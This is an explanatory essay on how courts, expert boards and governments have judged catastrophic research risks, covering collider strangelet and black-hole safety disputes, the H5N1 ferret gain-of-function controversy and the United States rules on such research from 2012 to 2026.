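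Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they said it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were at their upper limit of 2 in a billion per year, we would expect one disaster in that time.

Kent understood that the American government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the uncorrected report. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it.

He also asked what risk would be acceptable. British rules for nuclear waste limited some risks to 1 in a million per year, for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaled up to the world's population, the same policy would require a risk far below 1 in 10^15 per year. If future generations count too, the limit falls to about 1 in 10^22.

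De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid is, at roughly 1 in a billion per year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die naturally. He partly accepted a different objection, that his calculation left out the benefits of the research. His criticism is convincing against the claim that the cosmic-ray bounds were enough on their own, but it does not affect the theoretical case against strangelets, on which the revised Brookhaven report mainly relied.

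### The lawsuits

Walter Wagner, who had earlier sued over RHIC, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in March 2008 to stop the LHC. They relied on an American law that requires an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action". Judge Helen Gillmor therefore had to decide how far the LHC was an American project (*Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008). The United States had paid $531 million towards construction, less than a tenth of the cost, and had a non-voting seat on CERN's council. Gillmor found that this involvement was not a major federal action, so the court had no power to hear the case.

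Gillmor had the CERN safety review and a brief from three physicists, including Wilczek. She did not need to evaluate either document. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that people should pursue policy disagreements through the political process. That process offered the plaintiffs little, because by her own findings American politicians had no vote at CERN.

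The appeal failed for a different reason. To bring a case in federal court, a person must show a credible threat of harm that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner's fear was speculative and that the American government did not control the collider. CERN was not a party because nobody had properly served it with the lawsuit, so a ruling for Wagner would have had no effect.

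A German citizen living in Zurich had a better legal route, because Germany is a member of CERN and votes on its council. She asked the courts to make the German government press for limiting the LHC's energy to a level that older colliders had already reached. Courts in Cologne and Münster refused in 2008, and she took the case to Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010).

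The court held that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act, and that current science must "practically exclude" a disaster on an apocalyptic scale. The complaint failed despite this strict standard. In the English wording of the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the complainant was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". Some of her supporting ideas were unpublished and not worked out even in outline. The judges reasoned that if critics could demand that the state disprove every warning, they could stop any research project by inventing a disaster to fit it.

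The judges also held that the government has to gather the evidence and assess the risk, while the courts only check that it has done so and do not decide scientific controversies themselves. The complainant objected that the government had simply adopted the majority view, but the judges ruled that it could rely on established knowledge. They did not discuss who had written the safety reviews.

Opponents also went to the European Court of Human Rights in August 2008. The court took three days to refuse an emergency order to suspend the LHC, but the complaint itself remained open, according to a Science 2.0 blog post from the time, *stop cern euro court action slips and slides forward*.

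### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute generalised the problem that Kent had found. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's probability of disaster holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the safety argument is sound. Then:

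P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The figure in the report is P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Suppose that a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The first half of the formula comes to just under 1 in a billion. The second half is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is about 1 in 10 million, roughly a hundred times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

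The result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody can measure:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total risk, where the report says 1 in a billion | Expected deaths among 6.5 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (Ord and colleagues' own example) | About 1 in 1 million | About 6,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million | About 660 |
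| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 900 million | About 7 |

There is some evidence about how often scientific work contains serious errors. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physics may be more reliable, but the strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole calculation would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. Such errors have affected serious experiments. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

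The second number, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is a guess, as Ord and colleagues admit. They think few people would dispute that "we really have very little idea" what it should be. The physicists' best reply comes from Jaffe and colleagues, who argue that the assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. A flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger, so this chance may be extremely small. If it is, the correction hardly matters, as the table's last row shows.

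Another objection is that an error could mean the true risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated risk is already close to zero, almost any error will mean the true risk is higher. For the same reason, the formula matters less when the stated risk is substantial, as in some disputed estimates of laboratory escape.

Critics also say that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so. This answers the pencil example but doesn't settle how plausible a mechanism has to be. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the same objection, usually called "Pascal's mugging", relies partly on judging the people who raise the concern. It also argues that decision-makers often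 must use rough probabilities drawn from expert opinion.

Ord and colleagues praised the analysis of black-hole risk at the LHC for using three separate lines of argument, so that if one failed the next could still hold. They did not conclude that the LHC was dangerous, but they thought the 2008 safety report should not be treated as final and wanted an interdisciplinary group to continue the work.

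### What a judge can examine

Judges who cannot evaluate the physics can still examine how the physicists reached their conclusion. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, argued in his book *Catastrophe* (2004) that lawyers needed to understand more science and that experiments such as RHIC should face a cost-benefit analysis. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson doubts that the usual legal balancing can handle harm on this scale, because even a tiny probability of losing the whole planet can outweigh every benefit. He proposes that courts look instead for signs of defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, or bias and outside influence. Courts already consider several of these when a case depends on expert witnesses.

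Conflicts of interest are the easiest to see. The RHIC report did better on this test than the LHC review, because four outsiders wrote the former and five CERN theorists wrote the latter. But Johnson notes that every potential expert has a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in not being killed by a black hole. CERN claims that half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research, and Kent himself thanked CERN for financial support. The city manager of Cambridge expected the same difficulty when he chose his board in 1976. A judge could respond by giving more weight to conclusions that go against an expert's interests.

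Independence also depends on how a laboratory organises its review. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommends that one team argue for safety while another tries to find flaws. A judge can find out whether anyone was assigned to find flaws, and whether apparently separate opinions come from the same people. For example, Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote both CERN's 2008 review and the main paper on black holes. Public bodies can also employ their own scientists. The German parliament's research service had a physicist on its staff examine the black-hole question, which resulted in the report *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008).

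Past errors show how far to trust the experts' assurances. The claim of a "comfortable margin" was withdrawn, and RHIC ran for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if colliders and cosmic rays did destroy planets, anyone looking at the evidence would be on a planet that had survived. The researchers corrected for this and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* adds that later work in string theory undermined Wilczek's assumptions about why colliders could not make black holes. This record justifies asking for another review, but it does not show that a collider is dangerous, and a field that finds and corrects its mistakes may be more trustworthy than one that reports none.

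Finally, a judge can ask whether the experts published their reasoning. In a later paper, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson reports that Mangano cited a black-hole risk below 1 in 10^40 at an Oxford conference, although physicists had published no such figure. Outsiders, even those without training in the field, can check a figure only if the calculation behind it is published. Johnson, a law professor, questioned a published bound that Kent had accidentally doubled, for example, and Kent issued a correction in 2015.

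## The bird flu experiments: an expert board decides, 2011–2017

In late 2011 the American government asked a board of scientists and security specialists whether two journals should print the full details of experiments on a deadly bird flu virus. The board advised against it, then changed its mind within months. Over the next six years the dispute spread from publication to funding. The government paused such research, commissioned studies of its risks and ethics, and adopted new rules for approving it. Experts dominated every step, and they disagreed far more sharply than the physicists who had reviewed the colliders.

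### The ferret experiments

The H5N1 virus was devastating bird populations and had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. They had probably caught it directly from birds, because it did not spread from person to person. Health officials feared it might evolve to do so. With funding from the American government, two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, separately altered the virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets.

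According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* (2021), both groups were looking for genetic markers of spread among mammals, which health agencies could watch for in wild viruses. Supporters also hoped the results would help with vaccines. Some microbiologists argued that only an experiment could prove that H5N1 was able to spread between mammals at all.

Critics doubted the practical benefits. They argued that a natural pandemic strain might differ from the laboratory ones, surveillance might be too weak to catch it in time, and manufacturers were unlikely to make a vaccine in advance. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the markers in virus samples there. The critics replied that nobody knew whether those strains were more dangerous than others. The experts GAO interviewed years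 later split evenly on whether research of this kind had helped.

### Withhold, then publish

Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. American officials then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (2022) lists the board as 15 non-voting federal agencies and 25 voting members with expertise in fields such as microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing. The list includes no lay members.

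The board could only advise. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the main findings but remove details that would help someone misuse them. Authorised researchers would still get the full version, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* (2013). Paul Keim, who chaired the board, said anthrax was not scary at all compared with the virus.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They defended the work as safe and important but acknowledged the intense public debate. The pause lasted a year, and the researchers themselves decided when to end it.

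The board met again in March 2012 and reversed its advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the board voted unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the other. By then Fouchier had explained that his virus spread less readily than seasonal flu and that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told *Science* that the original paper had led members to believe that airborne infection was also lethal. So the experts had been mistaken about a basic fact when they first judged the work, and they learned otherwise only because the argument continued.

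The board reviewed the experiments at the publication stage, when the viruses already existed, because the government had no general policy for research that might create a pandemic pathogen. NSABB had proposed a review system for dual-use research in June 2007. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2016) notes that the government adopted no policy until the H5N1 papers prompted one almost five years later.

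The March 2012 policy required federal agencies to review research with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins more closely if it was likely to have any of seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily. The policy would have covered both ferret studies. But Epstein points out that it set no higher standard for research that might start a pandemic than for other dual-use research of concern.

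In February 2013 the health department added stricter rules for H5N1 alone, after consulting flu researchers from several countries at a workshop. A proposal to make the virus spread through the air between mammals now had to meet seven conditions. For example, the question had to matter greatly to public health, and there had to be no safer way to answer it. Epstein thinks the most important condition was that the virus could also arise naturally. Without this rule, scientists might build a pathogen that would never have threatened anyone, and their own laboratory would be the only likely source of an outbreak.

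### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 American government laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax samples that they believed were dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of the accidents involved engineered viruses, but they undermined the assurance that the best laboratories did not make such mistakes.

Scientists formed rival groups. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that researchers could do the work safely and that its benefits were hard to assess beforehand because the results were often unexpected.

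On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Every federal agency had to comply, but an agency head could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) counted more than 250 active NIH projects with one of these viruses in the title, so the pause affected only a small part of the field.

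People disagreed about what the pause covered. In 2014 NIH funded a study of bat coronaviruses, conducted partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people later argued that the pause should have included it. Others replied that the altered virus was no more transmissible than the original, since both could infect human cells. NIH reportedly concluded that the pause did not apply.

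### How many deaths to expect

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security centre, supported the pause and showed how a risk assessment might work. They estimated the expected deaths from one laboratory working for one year on a virulent flu virus that could spread between people:

expected deaths = chance of infection × chance of spread × deaths in a pandemic

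They estimated the chance of infection from American reports from 2004 to 2010, which recorded four accidental infections in BSL-3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. Simple models put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year that an accidental infection would start a pandemic.

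To estimate deaths, they assumed that the virus would infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world's 7 billion people, the same share as in past flu pandemics, and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected. They put the toll of a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, and the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

The lower death figure of 2 million appears to be a mistake. Their lowest inputs give 0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01, or about 17 million deaths, and 0.01 per cent of 17 million is 1,700, close to their 2,000. If a pandemic killed 2 million people, the low end of the expected toll would be 200.

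Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge their numbers. They wrote that the numbers might be too high, because flu laboratories often take more precautions than an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. They added that the numbers could also be too low, because other countries might have lower standards than the United States and the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the BSL-3 infection rate look lower than it was.

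Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the same accident records and reached a very different answer for his own laboratory. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the chance of a viral infection below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He then made three reductions:

- He divided by 10 for sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs.
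- He took off 65 per cent because the workers were vaccinated.
- He took off 80 per cent of what remained because anyone exposed would receive antiviral drugs at once.

This left about 1 in 10 million per worker per year, or 1 in a million for a laboratory that ten people could enter.

To estimate the chance of spread, he started from the same 5 to 60 per cent. He divided by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the hospital would quarantine anyone exposed, and by 2 because the ferret viruses were less transmissible than pandemic flu. He concluded that an infection that spread to someone else would happen "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years".

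| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% | About 2,000-fold |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Chance of both, per laboratory-year | About 0.01–0.1% | At most about 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million-fold |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 2 million–1.4 billion (as published) | No figure | |
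| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000–1.4 million | No figure | |

Most of the gap therefore comes from the different estimates of the chance of spread, and nearly all of that difference comes from the two factors of 100, for reduced shedding and quarantine. Fouchier also called his opponents' death figures unrealistic, because unrecorded mild cases make H5N1 look deadlier than it is. This hardly affects the comparison, since his probabilities imply only about 0.04 expected deaths per laboratory-year even with 1.4 billion deaths.

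Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed both factors. They calculated from clinical studies that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They called the quarantine figure arbitrary because no data supported it. Quarantine also works only if somebody notices the exposure, and one published simulation estimated a chance of around 5 to 15 per cent that nobody would. If that is right, even perfect quarantine could reduce the chance of spread only 7- to 20-fold.

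They also challenged the infection rate. Under a standard statistical rule, if no infections occur in a given number of laboratory-years, the highest plausible rate is three divided by that number. Three divided by 2,044 is about 0.15 per cent, not far below their original 0.2 per cent. Many workers in the accident records were already vaccinated or received prompt treatment, so Fouchier had partly counted those protections twice. In three recent CDC accidents, staff had taken dangerous material out of the secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless, and workers in the next laboratory would have had none of Fouchier's safeguards.

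These objections are convincing about the chance of spread, because Fouchier's result depends on large factors that nobody had measured. His figure is also far smaller than the chance of a mistake in his reasoning, the problem that Ord and colleagues raised about colliders. But the objections do not establish the upper end of his critics' range, which assumes a virus as deadly as H5N1 and as contagious as pandemic flu. Fouchier was also right that an average over many laboratories may overstate the risk in an unusually careful one. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that a risk assessment should take his precautions into account, and left impartial assessors to decide by how much. But the government had to make policy for every laboratory it might fund, including less careful ones.

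Both sides' arguments depended on how well ferret results applied to people. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people, but his critics pointed out that the research was useful only if ferret results predicted how the virus would behave in people. Defenders of the research replied that anyone who doubted the benefits for that reason should also doubt the risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby responded with a hypothetical case in which one ferret-adapted strain in four would be dangerous to people. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered exceptionally high, while health agencies relying on the ferret results would focus on the wrong strain three times out of four.

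### The commissioned studies

NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to make the independent assessment that critics had demanded. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent, and considered deliberate misuse about as serious a risk. This range covers the whole country, so it implies less danger per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated. But even its lower end is more than 600,000 times Fouchier's figure for his own laboratory, a difference too large for the number of laboratories to explain.

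Gryphon did not quantify the benefits because it lacked the data. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), members of the firm, wrote about the assessment in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, a title that fairly describes the state of the evidence.

NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis for NSABB from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, doubted that a risk-benefit assessment could settle the matter, even with good data. He illustrated this with invented figures. In his example, without the research there is a 10 per cent chance of a natural H5N1 pandemic that kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million. With the research, better control measures might reduce the expected toll of a natural pandemic to 7 million, but laboratory accidents and misuse would add 2.66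 million. The total would be 9.66 million, slightly lower than without the research.

Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths would therefore allow the research. However, the research also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an engineered pandemic that kills between 1 billion and 2.5 billion people, so someone who accepts the same figures but most wants to avoid the worst outcome would refuse it. Selgelid argued that in a democracy the choice between these attitudes to risk should reflect what the public thinks.

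He proposed eight criteria for judging a study:

- the importance of the public health question
- how likely the study is to answer it, and to bring benefits that outweigh the risks
- whether safer research would do as well, and whether the scientists have taken reasonable precautions
- how well the world could manage the risks
- whether the risks and benefits fall fairly, and whether anyone would compensate the victims of an accident
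- how far the decision reflects the public's values and attitude to risk
- the quality of the evidence on all these points
- how far other countries accept the research, and whether anyone has consulted them.

The 2013 rules had set conditions that every study must meet. Selgelid instead treated his criteria as matters of degree, so a study could be more or less acceptable. He thought nobody could say exactly when a risk becomes "manageable", and that strict conditions might rule out a study whose benefits justified its dangers. He admitted that his approach gives no clear answer in the middle of the range. A funder that wants to approve a project could also use this flexibility to excuse a serious weakness, which is harder to do under fixed conditions.

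### The 2017 framework

In May 2016 NSABB recommended additional review for "gain-of-function research of concern", a small category of especially dangerous work. It advised the government to lift the funding pause once a system to oversee such research was in place. The White House issued guidance for federal agencies in January 2017, and in December the health department published its own framework and lifted the pause, which had lasted just over three years.

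The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024) quotes the definition. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is probably highly transmissible, able to spread uncontrollably among people, and likely to cause serious illness or death. It counts as enhanced if someone has increased its transmissibility or virulence. Viruses found in nature do not count, however dangerous. The government also kept fixed conditions that a project must meet to receive funding, rather than adopting Selgelid's sliding scale.

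The framework covered only research that the health department funded, so privately funded laboratories were exempt. The White House guidance was meant for other agencies too, but the Congressional Research Service found that no other department set up such a review. Critics complained that outsiders could not see how reviewers reached their decisions. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) recommended that the government publish its reviews in advance and have senior officials sign off on approvals. The government issued a replacement policy in 2024 and a stricter one in 2026.

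### Who had a say

The government consulted widely among professionals between 2014 and 2016. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, held two international symposia, and NSABB heard from virologists, critics of the research and ethicists. Members of the public could send written comments. Experts used this route too, including Lipsitch and Inglesby, who submitted their paper through it. The process included nothing like the residents' board in Cambridge.

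Few people openly argued for leaving the public out. Selgelid found a clear consensus in the literature for wider consultation and more openness, and prominent supporters of the research shared it. But there are good reasons to give experts the main role. Someone has to read the dangerous details to judge them, and every extra reader increases the chance of a leak. Selgelid warned that reviewing individual proposals in public might spread hazardous information. Much of the dispute also concerned technical matters, such as how much virus a vaccinated person sheds. NSABB could change its advice in 2012 partly because its members understood Fouchier's clarifications. Wider consultation also takes time, and *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* warned that the longer the pause lasted, the more likely important work was to go undone.

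The case against rests partly on conflicts of interest. David Relman, a microbiologist, complained that many of the discussions had involved only infectious disease researchers and had not dealt adequately with their conflicts of interest. He thought it wrong to endanger large numbers of people while consulting only scientists, and worse to consult only a few of them. Fouchier declared that American and European agencies funded his transmission research. NIH had paid for the H5N1 studies and also commissioned the risk assessment and the ethical analysis. The 2013 rules were meant to reduce this problem by moving the final review from the funding agency to the health department, but NIH is part of that department.

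The need for secrecy is only a limited reason to exclude the public. It applies to laboratory methods, but Fouchier and his critics published every number in their dispute. A panel of citizens could have examined those numbers, asked both sides about quarantine and undetected infections, and said how much risk it would accept for a possible improvement in surveillance, without learning how to make the virus.

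People in other countries had even less influence than Americans, although a pandemic would reach them too. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that a government usually learned about such research abroad only when a journal published it. Selgelid's analysis also quotes Alta Charo, who expected the benefits to go disproportionately to wealthy countries with good health care. A poorer country could therefore face the same virus with less chance of getting a vaccine.

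## The American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, 2025–2026

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, and in July 2026 his administration issued a standing policy against it. Scientists and security specialists had shaped the earlier rules, but this time Trump made the main decision. Experts still judge which experiments it covers.

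### How COVID-19 brought the research into politics

Early in 2020 some people began to suggest that the virus behind COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. Scientific institutions and much of the press dismissed this as a conspiracy theory, and in March a group of scientists wrote in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, that the evidence overwhelmingly pointed to wildlife. According to *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a spring 2025 essay in The New Atlantis, that consensus was weaker than it looked. By spring 2021 the White House had begun an investigation, which mainly showed how divided the experts and intelligence agencies were. Most scientists still think the virus probably passed naturally from animals to people. Several federal agencies, including the CIA, favour a laboratory leak, but only with "low" or "moderate" confidence.

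Gain-of-function research came into the dispute because the NIH had funded a bat coronavirus study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit. The study had continued through the 2014 funding pause, and the health department's expert panel never reviewed it under the 2017 framework. Many people found it hard to accept that such a controversial project had needed no extra review, whether or not it had anything to do with the pandemic.

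GAO found no source that identified an outbreak or illness as definitively resulting from gain-of-function research of concern. In 2024 a US House subcommittee raised the possibility that COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident involving such research. Lawmakers were still arguing about COVID-19's origin when the new policy came out in 2026, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

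The pandemic also made it easier to imagine the harm a pathogen could do if it escaped from a lab. In August 2020, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, two prominent defenders of the research, conceded that their opponents had been right about how vulnerable the world was. Americans' views on the origin of the virus came to divide along party lines. Trump then filled the two most relevant health jobs, making Robert F. Kennedy Jr. health secretary and Jay Bhattacharya director of NIH. Both blamed this kind of research for the pandemic. Neither specialized in virology, as Kennedy is a lawyer and Bhattacharya a physician and health economist.

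### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

The Biden administration had already written stricter rules. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) made recommendations in March 2023. In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a policy that merged the separate systems for dual-use research of concern and for enhanced pandemic pathogens, and gave universities a year to prepare. COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy "vastly expands" the list of agents and experiments that needed review, and warned of heavy new burdens. Opponents of the research thought the policy was too weak because the agencies that funded the experiments would still decide which ones needed the toughest review.

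Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. As the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains, the order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, and listed the activities it covered. It required the government to:

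- revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days
- end federal funding for such research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight
- suspend federally funded DGOF research in the United States until the new policy was ready
- draw up a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

Sources disagree about when the administration dropped the 2024 policy. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) dates the policy's suspension to January 2025. But NIH did not withdraw its instructions for implementing it until 7 May, and the Congressional Research Service describes institutions as ready to comply on 6 May. Universities apparently kept preparing after January for rules that never took effect.

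At the signing, Bhattacharya said that this research does not protect anyone from pandemics and that with the order "the public can say 'no, don't take this risk.'" Some opponents of the research were disappointed that the final order only suspended the American work, because an earlier draft had reportedly included an immediate ban on funding.

### Forty suspended projects

NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research two days after the order. In June it told researchers it would suspend existing projects too, and in July it announced that it was suspending 40. Even opponents of the research criticised the list of suspended projects. According to Britschgi, the list included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public, and almost no work on viruses.

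Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading opponent of the research, accused NIH's virology staff of having "nullified" the order by failing to report their own projects. He said that dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the new definition. His claim about the staff's motives is an inference from the list. The order's wording may also have shaped the list, since many ordinary experiments on bacteria change how harmful the bacteria are. Either way, the president relied on specialists inside the agency to find the dangerous experiments, and their list did not match his administration's stated concern.

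OSTP missed its deadline of 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist, had reviewed drafts of the policy as an NIH contractor until he lost the position in August. He saw no practical reason for the delay and told Britschgi that the arguments inside NIH were mostly about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. The policy came out almost eleven months late.

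### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. Earlier policies relied heavily on lists of pathogens. The new one instead applies a two-part test to research with any biological agent that can cause harm, including harm to animals, crops or materials. The first part asks whether the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

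1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or making a vaccine against it less effective
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
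7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that health authorities have eradicated.

The second part is whether the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harms to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm commodity. A crop disease that cannot infect people might therefore qualify. Harm from published information also counts.

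The policy relies heavily on the second part to separate dangerous research from routine research. A scientist who studies how a common bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic may produce the third outcome, but the ban applies only if the result could also do significant damage to society. The policy gives no number of deaths, sum of money or probability at which damage becomes "significant". This lets reviewers consider unfamiliar risks, but two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same experiment.

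The policy covers experiments that have a substantial risk of one of the outcomes, whether or not the researchers intend it. The researchers who made the vaccine-resistant mousepox strain in 2001 were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice, so a rule based on their intentions would have missed the danger. The ban does not cover research that weakens a dangerous natural pathogen or leaves it unchanged, though The New Atlantis points out that an accident during such work could also start an outbreak.

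A second category, "potential DGOF research", is eligible for federal money after review. It covers work that experts would expect to produce one of the seven outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define the "substantial risk" that triggers the ban. For research that could seriously damage society, the categories work roughly as follows:

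| Chance of one of the seven outcomes | Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | Neither | Allowed |
| Non-trivial | Potential DGOF research | Allowed after review, with changes to prevent the outcome |
| Substantial, or the outcome is the aim | DGOF research | Prohibited |

### How one proposal would go through the system

Suppose a university virologist wants to study why an animal virus infects only some species, and one of her experiments might change which species it can infect. Before she applies for federal money, she has to decide whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, potential DGOF research or neither, and attest to her answer in writing. An official at her university certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.

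If a researcher thinks her project may fall into either category, she works with her university's institutional review entity on an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. This committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise in the life sciences, none of whom may have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages but does not require universities to add people from the local community. By contrast, NIH requires two outside members on an institutional biosafety committee (IBC).

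If a funding agency is interested in the proposal, she and the committee must write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place. For example, she might have to use a weakened virus or study one viral protein on its own. Better containment for the prohibited experiment would not be enough.

The agency sends these documents to a new independent third-party review body, which serves the whole government. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". The agency then decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the university committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If her results suggest that the work may have become DGOF research, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

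If she had instead attested that her project fell into neither category, the project might have avoided the review body altogether. The funding agency should check her answer, and the review body may audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum. If ten negative attestations in a year were wrong, random audits at the maximum rate would catch only two or three of them for review on average.

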